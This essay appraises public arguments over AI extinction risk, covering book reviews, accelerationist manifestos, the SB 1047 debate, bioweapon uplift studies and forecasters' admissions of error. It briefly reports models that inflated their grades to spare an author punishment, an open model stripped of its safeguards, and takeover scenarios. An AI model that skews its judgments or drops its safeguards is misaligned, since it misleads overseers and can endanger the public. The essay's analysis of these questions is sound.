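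Yudkowsky and Soares are slightly less certain of extinction than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the book, relays an estimate from commenters that the two put the chance of survival at roughly 0.5% to 2%. This estimate is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide. The title is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, so humanity's overall chances would be better than this if governments might prevent that.

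### Objections to the conclusion

Reviewers who worry about AI mostly accepted that a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) compares human plans to contain one with a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent in order to eat ice cream. But the reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offered little argument for a premise it needed, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer believed most intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about that premise. The reviewer also guessed that current projects will produce AI that is superhuman in some respects but well short of general superintelligence, which is consistent with the claim in the book's title.

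Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes a similar objection, that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added evidence against its main point, which few reviewers do. In an Anthropic experiment, models graded transcripts and gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer took this as a sign that AI might be starting to want things.

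In Transformer's *Book Review* (2025), Shakeel Hashim asked why an AI with different goals from people's would have to exterminate them. He noted that people have goals monkeys don't share but still keep monkeys around.

The economist Robin Hanson, an outside critic, objected that the argument would make any large change in the world just as frightening, because it assumes that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later. He doubted that training is so uninformative, and thought people might go on influencing AI for a long time by rewarding some kinds of behavior and reacting against others.

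### Objections to the confidence

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) was the harshest review from within the camp. Collier, who says she is seriously worried about superintelligence, complains that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand and concluded that its values would become alien as it improved itself. The book argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it rather than craft it by hand.

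This is a strong objection. If Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster whether AI was crafted or grown, then learning that it is grown can't be what makes him confident. He could reply that he has found a second route to the same disaster, but his confidence would still depend mainly on the older argument, which the book hardly explains.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by a researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, describes the gap more exactly. The two often say that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone dies. The researcher has a good deal of sympathy for that claim, but Yudkowsky and Soares also state or imply the version in their book's title, which drops the qualification about techniques. For that version, they need to assume that nothing people learn before superintelligence arrives will change the outcome. By then, researchers may have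 had years of practice with powerful AI that visibly misbehaved. The book barely discusses this, although Christiano had put it first on his list of disagreements three years earlier.

Will MacAskill also rejected the claim that extinction was nearly certain. He considered the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. He preferred to try many partial remedies at once.

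### Objections to the presentation

Hashim agreed with the book's message but disliked nearly everything about its style. He called the prose smug, thought five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl were misplaced, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies in the most shocking way possible. He argued that they didn't need to dwell on bombing data centers, because all international agreements rest implicitly on force. The former colleague loved the writing. The Spectator found the argument urgent but "not well developed".

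Reviewers disagreed about a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares quote plans such as having AI solve the alignment problem, and remark that engineers who respect a problem don't talk like that, but alchemists did. Hashim thought the remark was incisive. Collier replied that the optimists respect the problem but expect AI to improve more gradually, and that real alchemists wrote detailed, practical notes. The passage's rating for describing opponents fairly is "partly met". People have proposed these plans, but a slogan leaves out the reasons for them, such as Christiano's view that checking research is much easier than producing it.

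The *New York Times* reviewer was plainly wrong to complain that the book defines neither "intelligence" nor "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that the definitions are on pages 20 and 4. Readers can check this in the book without knowing anything about AI.

### Praise without agreement

The book's website prints endorsements from people who don't share its certainty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was skeptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but conceded that his skepticism might be a failure of imagination. Bengio wrote that exploring such possibilities "helps surface critical risks", which he could believe without accepting the book's thesis or its odds. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke found the account of the risks compelling and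 recommended the book. Jon Wolfsthal, once a national security adviser in the White House, went further and praised the case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity.

Not all of these people agree that extinction is nearly certain. To its credit, the website openly prints Shanahan's doubts.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book but doubted that superintelligence was close and did not find zero odds of survival credible. Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the launch, described himself as somewhat skeptical. Mowshowitz would add "probably" to the title. Scott Alexander also recommended the book to general readers, though Collier notes that he and Mowshowitz are much less certain of its main premise than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

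### How Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies replied

In an early version of her review, Collier argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't. Collier reported his answer but disagreed, arguing that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to solve the problem.

Yudkowsky replied in more detail to the entrepreneur Emmett Shear, who endorsed the book but strongly disagrees with him. Shear had suggested that developers should not give a superintelligence a fixed goal. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose goals changed inconsistently would be in conflict with its future self, and would rewrite itself to prevent the change. He called Shear's reasons transparently bad, but he also offered to show how the system would fail, provided Shear first wrote it down formally.

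The objection about learning before superintelligence arrives has also drawn responses, mostly outside the book. The former colleague links to one debate about it with MIRI staff and another between Yudkowsky and Alexander. Because the other side has responded, this is not dialogic irrationality, but someone who reads only the book will not learn how serious the objection is. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore get a rating of "partly met" for answering critics.

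Some defenders referred reviewers to the book's long online supplement. In a comment on Transformer's review, a reader answered the point about monkeys with a link to a page on why people keep horses. The reader added that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, so monkeys' survival is not due to people treasuring them. This was a good reply, but the reviewer at The Argument found it exasperating to search chapter-by-chapter notes for steps missing from the argument, and the former colleague thought the parts of the supplement they had read were somewhat weaker than the book.

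Even sympathetic readers found problems with the supplement. Like the Mechanize founders, an online commentator known as Janus complained that its examples of alien AI behavior are not especially alien. Mowshowitz agreed, and explained that milder examples were easier for readers to believe. Choosing milder examples may be a sensible way to persuade readers, but it makes the evidence weaker, because skeptics can judge only the cases they are shown.

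Mowshowitz answered Hanson point by point. He accepted that one of Hanson's doubts was reasonable, denied that the book claims training reveals nothing about later goals, and defended the claim that human influence would fade once AI was far more capable than people.

Other critics got less of an answer. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the arguments fatally flawed. Mowshowitz at least gave a reason for objecting, complaining that Aron never explained the flaws apart from a quibble about the word "wanting". Janus guessed that anyone who calls Yudkowsky "obviously wrong" is not very smart. Mowshowitz preferred to think that such people are choosing not to think well, which is not much kinder. He also called confidence that people would keep control of a superintelligence "Obvious Nonsense" and said that this should need almost no argument, which comes close to what Anderson calls arrogance.

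### Honest belief and justified belief

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, defended the tone of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He said they might be overconfident but would do the world a disservice if they hid how confident they were. MIRI's 2024 strategy similarly calls candid communication "a good default".

Anderson's criteria separate honesty from epistemic responsibility. Ladish's defense of Yudkowsky and Soares's honesty largely succeeds, since nothing suggests that they are exaggerating what they believe, though their moving between the qualified and unqualified titles is a small exception. Christiano's charge is about responsibility, and sincerity doesn't answer it, because a person can honestly report 98% confidence and still lack arguments that justify it.

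How strong would the arguments have to be? A reader who starts at even odds and ends at 98% needs evidence that is 49 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false. For 99.5% the figure is 199. The premises can be tested in a similar way. The Argument identifies four that bear on whether everyone would die:

- a superintelligence could destroy humanity;
- it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect;
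- all existing plans to prevent this will fail;
- nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals.

If a reader is 90% sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 98%, the reader has to be about 99.5% sure of each. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that extinction might come by another route if one premise failed, which would raise the overall probability. But the reviewer finished the book still uncertain about the second premise and thought it had barely defended the fourth, so for that reviewer, at least, the argument doesn't support the stated confidence.

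Ladish also hoped that people who criticize this confidence would criticize confident optimists too. That is fair, because LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction would need equally strong evidence. Mowshowitz considers 98% extreme but much less absurd than 2%.

Extinction need not be nearly certain to justify alarm. In an analogy reported by The Argument, Yudkowsky himself says people should ground a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing and run the tests afterward. The former colleague would have supported a book arguing only that survival is unclear and that developers should have to show an extremely low risk of extinction. The exact probability matters more for deciding what to do. Only a ban makes sense if every safety plan will fail, but research and incremental safeguards are worth a great deal if some might work, which is why so many of the people who do such work objected.

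### Who writes reviews

Those researchers have a reason to criticize a book that dismisses their projects as hopeless, and the former colleague openly worries about whom Yudkowsky and Soares might displace as public voices on AI. Even so, their criticism is better evidence of independence than their praise would be, because it was likely to annoy their allies.

Almost none of these responses come from the book's intended readers. Collier says the book was not written for her, and the former colleague admits to being bad at predicting how laypeople will respond. One reader posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* after seeing several insiders wonder what outsiders thought, but this reader had followed related blogs for years and picked up the book because of Alexander's review.

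Published reactions are also a poor guide to how common each opinion is among risk proponents. The endorsements on the book's website were selected, and an admirer compiled the largest collection of responses, although he included hostile ones. Published reactions also leave out any researchers who fully agreed but said nothing publicly, and any newcomers who disagreed but, like some in 2022, decided it was safer not to post.

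## What accelerationists and techno-optimists say in public

Accelerationists disagree with Yudkowsky about almost everything except the importance of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in nearly 100 AI developers, thinks AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created. He made his case in two essays in 2023. a16z published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June, and four months later *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) described the beliefs of a whole movement.

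### The case for speed

Andreessen argues that intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from health to income, and that AI can supply much more of it. He writes in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI will therefore cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His best example of harm from delay is nuclear power. President Nixon wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen blames excessive caution for the failure to build them.

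Whether this argument succeeds depends on how much delay would lower the chance of extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose that during a five-year delay, 1 million people a year die whom better medicine would have saved. Those 5 million people are about 1 in 1,600 of the world's 8 billion, so the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 3.75 points. Accelerationists therefore also have to claim that the risk is tiny or that delay would do little to reduce it.

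Andreessen also points out that new technologies from electric lighting to the internet caused panics. He concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. The history is good evidence about jobs, because earlier inventions could have caused mass unemployment and did not. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because if an earlier technology had caused it, nobody would be here to look back at the warnings.

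His third argument is about power. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that central planners never have the knowledge spread among millions of people. He thinks enforcing a ban on AI would take a world government that monitored every computer. A 2026 open letter quoted by Willison (2026) makes a related case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, proposes regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development.

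### Andreessen's answers

The June essay covers five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, increase inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen agrees that the last risk is real. He proposes addressing it with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI, such as cryptographic signatures that show whether a video is real.

He gives detailed arguments about the economy. He writes that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. Machines lower prices, he argues, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things and creates new jobs. Economists can dispute whether this would still hold if AI could do the new jobs too, but the argument has steps that a critic can examine.

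He says much less about extinction. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This doesn't address proponents' usual argument. Russell's coffee robot isn't alive either, and it disables the human only because that plan scores highest.

Andreessen then asks what would falsify the fear of AI and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, and the founders of Mechanize later discussed the first at length. But he moves on to why people believe AI is dangerous. Earlier in the essay, he wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". Yet about ten of the seventeen paragraphs on extinction are about motives, including a desire for credit, salaries, and membership of what he calls a cult.

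An investor at another venture firm complained in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen had psychoanalyzed his critics and made only one point about the issue itself, that AI isn't alive. The complaint is mostly fair, but it overlooks Andreessen's questions about falsification.

Andreessen also gets his opponents' main term wrong. He writes that people who fear extinction use the term "AI safety", while people worried about hate speech and misinformation use "AI alignment". Yudkowsky had been using "alignment" for the extinction problem for years, including in the 2022 post where he said humanity would not solve it.

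The manifesto has no argument about extinction. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "risk management" among the names for a "demoralization campaign". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but adds that the people who hold those ideas suffer from resentment. The two essays together receive a rating of "not met" for describing opponents fairly.

Andreessen does better on answering critics, graded "partly met". He debated AI risk with the writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast in the summer of 2023. But he permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, according to the article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In January 2026 his firm reissued its old podcast episodes about both essays, The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023)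 and Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The first episode's summary still presents fears of catastrophe as misplaced.

### Verdon and effective accelerationism

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints". The first is @BasedBeffJezos, the account Guillaume Verdon used when he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, argue from physics that matter tends to organize itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They see life, intelligence and markets as products of this tendency and want people to help it along. The obvious objection is that a tendency can be real without being good. People fight disease, for example, even though it also spreads by natural processes.

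They also write that the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen promises that machines will keep working for people, but a future in which machines had replaced people would satisfy Verdon's principles. Many proponents of AI risk would call that future the catastrophe they warn about. Verdon therefore disagrees with them partly about what is worth preserving, which no evidence about AI systems could settle.

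In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, for several hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy challenged Verdon's confidence in markets and asked how society should handle very dangerous technologies. Verdon argued that centralized control was the greater danger because it makes institutions slow to adapt. He rates at least "partly met" for answering critics because he agreed to a long debate with a determined opponent.

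### Whether the "black box" was open

Nobody can fully trace how large language models arrive at an answer, so people often call them black boxes. In 2023 Andreessen's firm told two governments that this problem no longer existed.

The first statement was in a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a committee of the UK House of Lords. Much of it was ordinary argument. The firm said that academics need open models because they can't afford to train their own, and that overbearing rules would hand leadership to China. But it also said that advocates of safety guidelines often object that AI models are black boxes, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

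In November 2023 the same claim appeared in an open letter to President Biden. The signatories included Andreessen, his co-founder Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun.

The claim was false. *Lies and deception* (2024), by the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely, quotes the head of Google DeepMind's team for reverse-engineering AI models calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Dario Amodei later wrote, in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". The mistake mattered because the firm was using the claim to show that open models were trustworthy.

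In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, publicly admitted that the claim was wrong, as did Carmack, who said he had not proofread the letter. But Hashim and Lovely found several months later that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page. He therefore gets "partly met" for admitting errors, since fully meeting that marker also requires no longer relying on the mistaken statement. Andreessen and LeCun also signed the false statement, which was addressed to a president, and Hashim and Lovely mention no correction by either. It isn't clear that either man was ever asked about it directly, so "no record" is the safer grade for both.

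Some critics claimed more than the evidence supports. An item from Scott Alexander's blog, copied on Scene Wiki, says that the firm was either ignorant of the field or committing perjury. Hashim and Lovely write that Casado had confessed to a lie. He had admitted that the statement was false, but not that anyone knew it was false at the time. Carmack's explanation suggests carelessness. Hashim and Lovely quote the firm accurately and name two opponents of regulation whom they consider fair, so they receive "partly met" for describing opponents fairly.

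In its February 2024 report, the Lords committee said the government was too narrowly focused on safety and should do more to promote open competition, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). This was close to what a16z wanted, but there is no evidence that the false sentence influenced the committee.

### What SB 1047 would have done

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers. The legislature passed it in August, and the governor vetoed it in September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists six sets of amendments between May and August, so a claim made about the bill in June could be out of date by September.

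The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, which wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false. The bill at that time required a certification under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not qualify.

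a16z made a narrower claim. According to its own explainer, which is listed on Longterm Wiki's *Andreessen Horowitz* page, a developer who misrepresented a model to the state could go to jail for perjury. That was accurate. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener on August 2 in a 14-page letter from a16z (2024). He agreed that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would have to swear to vague things, such as the size of harms a model might cause, and would fear prosecution for leaving one out. Wiener told Lawfare that some people at the firm were still telling developers the bill would send them to prison. Later that month legislators removed the perjury penalty.

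Another common claim was that SB-1047 would require developers to prove the impossible. Hashim and Lovely quote a16z as saying that developers must prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* says developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse. But the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. In August, a16z's Ramaswamy quoted this definition and complained that it was vague. He was right that it gave little guidance, but he didn't mention that it contradicted what a16z had been telling the public. The firm gets "not met" for admitting errors on this point. Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care".

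The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA, described the bill less accurately. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) claimed the bill aimed to prevent "any kind of foreseeable harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that passed, covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or crimes by a model that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and other harms of similar severity.

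### Startups and open models

Both sides got something wrong about startups. Wiener wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but in the same letter he said it also covered large models fine-tuned, or trained further, with a massive amount of computing power. Ramaswamy correctly pointed out that this second route had no minimum cost. An even earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, defined covered models more broadly, so startups had some reason to worry in the spring. The final version added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

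But Ramaswamy also misapplied the numbers. He wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Those models had passed that figure in their original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶, more than three times as high. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

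Ramaswamy compared the threshold to export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include an iPhone. The comparison is a reasonable warning about limits based on computing power alone. He noted that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a developer who starts at 10²⁵ operations reaches 10²⁶ in about 20 months. But a newly trained model also had to cost $100 million to be covered, which would exclude cheaper models however fast computers improved.

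The dispute over open models was about the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Opponents said nobody could release a model openly under such a rule, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the rule covered only models in the developer's possession. But Ramaswamy wrote that in the July draft, the words about control applied to modified and copied versions but not to the original model. In the version that passed, they apply to both, which suggests he had found a real drafting flaw. It was a small one, because the final bill counts even an unmodified copy as a derivative.

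Opponents had a better argument that did not depend on the kill switch. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that altered versions of their models wouldn't cause catastrophes, and it counted the removal of safeguards as an alteration. A developer can prevent people from removing the safeguards on a closed model but not on an open one, so a court might have decided that releasing a powerful open model was careless in itself. This is a prediction about courts, so nobody can check it against the bill's text.

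Ramaswamy and Wiener both meet the marker for answering critics. Ramaswamy took up Wiener's claims one by one and cited sections of the bill, and Wiener quoted his opponents before correcting them. Some opponents of the bill did not object to regulation itself. In an August 2024 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, a member of Congress supported AI governance but objected that the science of AI safety was too immature for the standards and tests the bill relied on.

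After the veto, Martin Casado of a16z urged lawmakers in a *Fortune* opinion piece to base AI policy on evidence and not on "existential angst" (Casado, 2024). The advice is sound, but his firm had not followed it when it wrote to the House of Lords.

### Open models and bioweapons

Some people on the risk side also made claims to policymakers in 2023 that were stronger than their evidence. They argued that open models would help terrorists make biological weapons, and several policy papers cited this as a reason to restrict the release of model weights.

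In the best-known experiment, Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked participants at a hackathon to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, 2023). Each participant used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, the ordinary one and one retrained to remove its safeguards. The ordinary version usually refused to help. The retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic viruses.

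In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in one policy paper. The only evidence the blogger found was a single experiment and some statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders couldn't see. The experiment shows that people can strip safeguards from an open model. But as 1a3orn objected, it doesn't show how much the model helped, because there was no control group that tried the same task with only a search engine. If 60% of people with the model had succeeded, and 55% of people with a search engine, the model would have added only 5 percentage points.

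In January 2024 the RAND Corporation reported that teams planning a biological attack with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 100 people the same month and found a slight benefit from GPT-4 that could have been due to chance. Both studies were small, and neither shows how much the models of 2026 would help.

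Gopal and colleagues described their method openly enough for a critic to see what was missing, so they meet the marker for opening work to scrutiny. Their conclusion still went beyond their data, and the policy papers that repeated it without mentioning the missing comparison misled their readers. The a16z statement on black boxes was worse in one respect, because experts already knew it was false, while the claim about bioweapons was unproven. SB 1047 sensibly excluded from its definition of critical harm any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

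### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's outlook. He thinks technology has made life enormously better and that delaying it does great harm. He also fears that rules meant to make AI safe would concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

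But Buterin makes an exception for AI. He argues that, unlike earlier inventions, which were tools, AI could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans and might not keep them around. He cites surveys in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% to 10% for extinction or something similar. He also uses the argument about shared means, which Andreessen never mentions, to explain why a machine could harm people without hating them.

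Buterin proposes to speed up some technologies more than others, an approach he calls "d/acc", with the "d" standing for "defensive" among other things. Vaccines, air filters and secure software make attacks harder without giving anyone new power over other people. A proponent could object that such defenses might not stop a superintelligence, and Buterin admits they may not be enough. He is optimistic about technology and hostile to central control, yet his essay states the case for AI risk in terms its supporters would accept.

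### "Regulatory capture" in 2026

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has since voiced the same suspicion as Andreessen about people who ask for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules in their own favor.

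Andreessen's 2023 essay makes a fuller version of this argument, saying that campaigns for regulation combine "Baptists", who sincerely want reform, with "bootleggers", who expect to profit from it. His example was the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest banks grew even larger. Amodei's company could benefit in the same way if smaller rivals could not afford the tests. Readers can check part of this by looking at which companies a proposed rule covers and what it would cost them.

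But the charge doesn't answer Amodei's claim that the models are dangerous. Andreessen conceded this when he wrote that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". Two words in a news report are also too little evidence to judge Sacks by.

The industry has also put money into elections. In 2025, Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that backs candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Transformer's analysis of the November 2026 midterms found that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favoring safety rules did well, though the issue of AI seems to have decided few races.

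## Admitted errors and changes of mind

Casado admitted that his firm's claim about black boxes was wrong, but the claim stayed at the top of his Twitter page. Even a public, explicit admission can change very little, so it is not enough to show that someone learns from mistakes.

### Four points to look for

An admission is informative to the extent that it does four things:

- It names the claim, precisely enough for a reader to look it up.
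- It says when the person made the claim.
- It explains the mistake, meaning why the person believed the claim and not just that events went the other way.
- It changes something the person still holds, such as a forecast or a rule of thumb.

The first two points let a reader check whether the person admitted the actual error or a milder one. The third matters because the same faulty reasoning may support the person's other claims.

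It also matters whether the person volunteered the admission or made it only after critics or reporters had raised the error. A forced admission still corrects the record, but it is weaker evidence that the person looks for their own mistakes.

A headline rarely makes clear both what someone used to believe and what they believe now. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One report from November, covered experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, but the quoted words alone don't show what the speaker was wrong about. A revised forecast is easier to use because it identifies the old claim and the new one. Nextgov/FCW reported under the same headline that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That revision concerns when superhuman AI will arrive, not what it will do.

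Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gave a much fuller account of his errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in August 2025 he predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He gives two main reasons for the error. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

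Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His account covers all four points, and other forecasters can use the explanation to check their own numbers.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten.

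The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew from about 260 to more than 400, even though the department now uses over 250 AI models.

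In May 2025, Hinton acknowledged to a *New York Times* reporter that his 2016 prediction about AI replacing radiologists was mistaken. He said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to do most medical image interpretation.

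Part of this defense is reasonable. Hinton had both forecast that AI would outperform radiologists and advised people to stop training them. Figures on jobs and pay refute the advice much more clearly than the forecast. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals would still need radiologists even if software read every image better. The economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened", which is true of the demand for radiologists but doesn't show whether they read scans better than AI.

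But if Hinton meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists made no sense even in 2016, because radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. His comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff was plainly about their careers. In the remarks these outlets report, he doesn't take back the advice, which was the part that could have done harm. Training a radiologist often takes five or six years after medical school, so hospitals that stopped taking trainees in 2016 would have had no new radiologists by about 2022, midway through a period when caseloads rose by 25%.

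Better reasoning was available long before 2025. The economist Joshua Gans heard the talk and found it compelling. His *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* recounts that he later worried he and his co-authors had simply repeated it in their book *Prediction Machines*. When he checked, he found that they had listed five jobs that people would still do with medical images, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine when they had information it lacked.

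"Wrong on the timing but not the direction" is also a weak admission, because almost anyone whose forecast has failed can say it. It is only informative if the person sets a new date, and the reports of Hinton's new prediction don't include one. To his credit, he admitted the error a year before his own outer limit of ten years ran out. He receives "partly met" for admitting errors here.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

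Hinton's other change of mind went in the opposite direction. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that July that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. According to Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article, both began to warn publicly about the risks that year, after the release of GPT-4.

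Hinton and Bengio each named their old belief, though neither cited a particular occasion on which he had stated it. Hinton better explained why he changed his mind. For decades he had assumed that artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain, and that making them more like brains would make them smarter. He came to suspect that they had an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one network can each learn something different and share it directly, while people have to pass on what they know in words. Bengio mostly cited the unexpectedly fast progress of systems such as ChatGPT, which explains what changed his mind but is less helpful for understanding what had been wrong with his earlier reasoning.

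Changing their minds led Hinton to give up his job so that he could speak freely and Bengio to turn his research toward safety. Robert Wright, a journalist who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, contrasts the "ebullient advocate" he met then with the "somber sage" of today (*I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, book excerpt, 2026).

In 2023 Hinton mainly changed his mind about how soon machines more intelligent than people might arrive, which made his existing worry about them urgent. He had already accepted much of the argument for danger by 2015, when he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He was also pessimistic then about how governments would use such machines, but he didn't expect them before 2070.

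### Dylan Matthews's reversal

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in *Vox* that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people. He took this back in April 2026 in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

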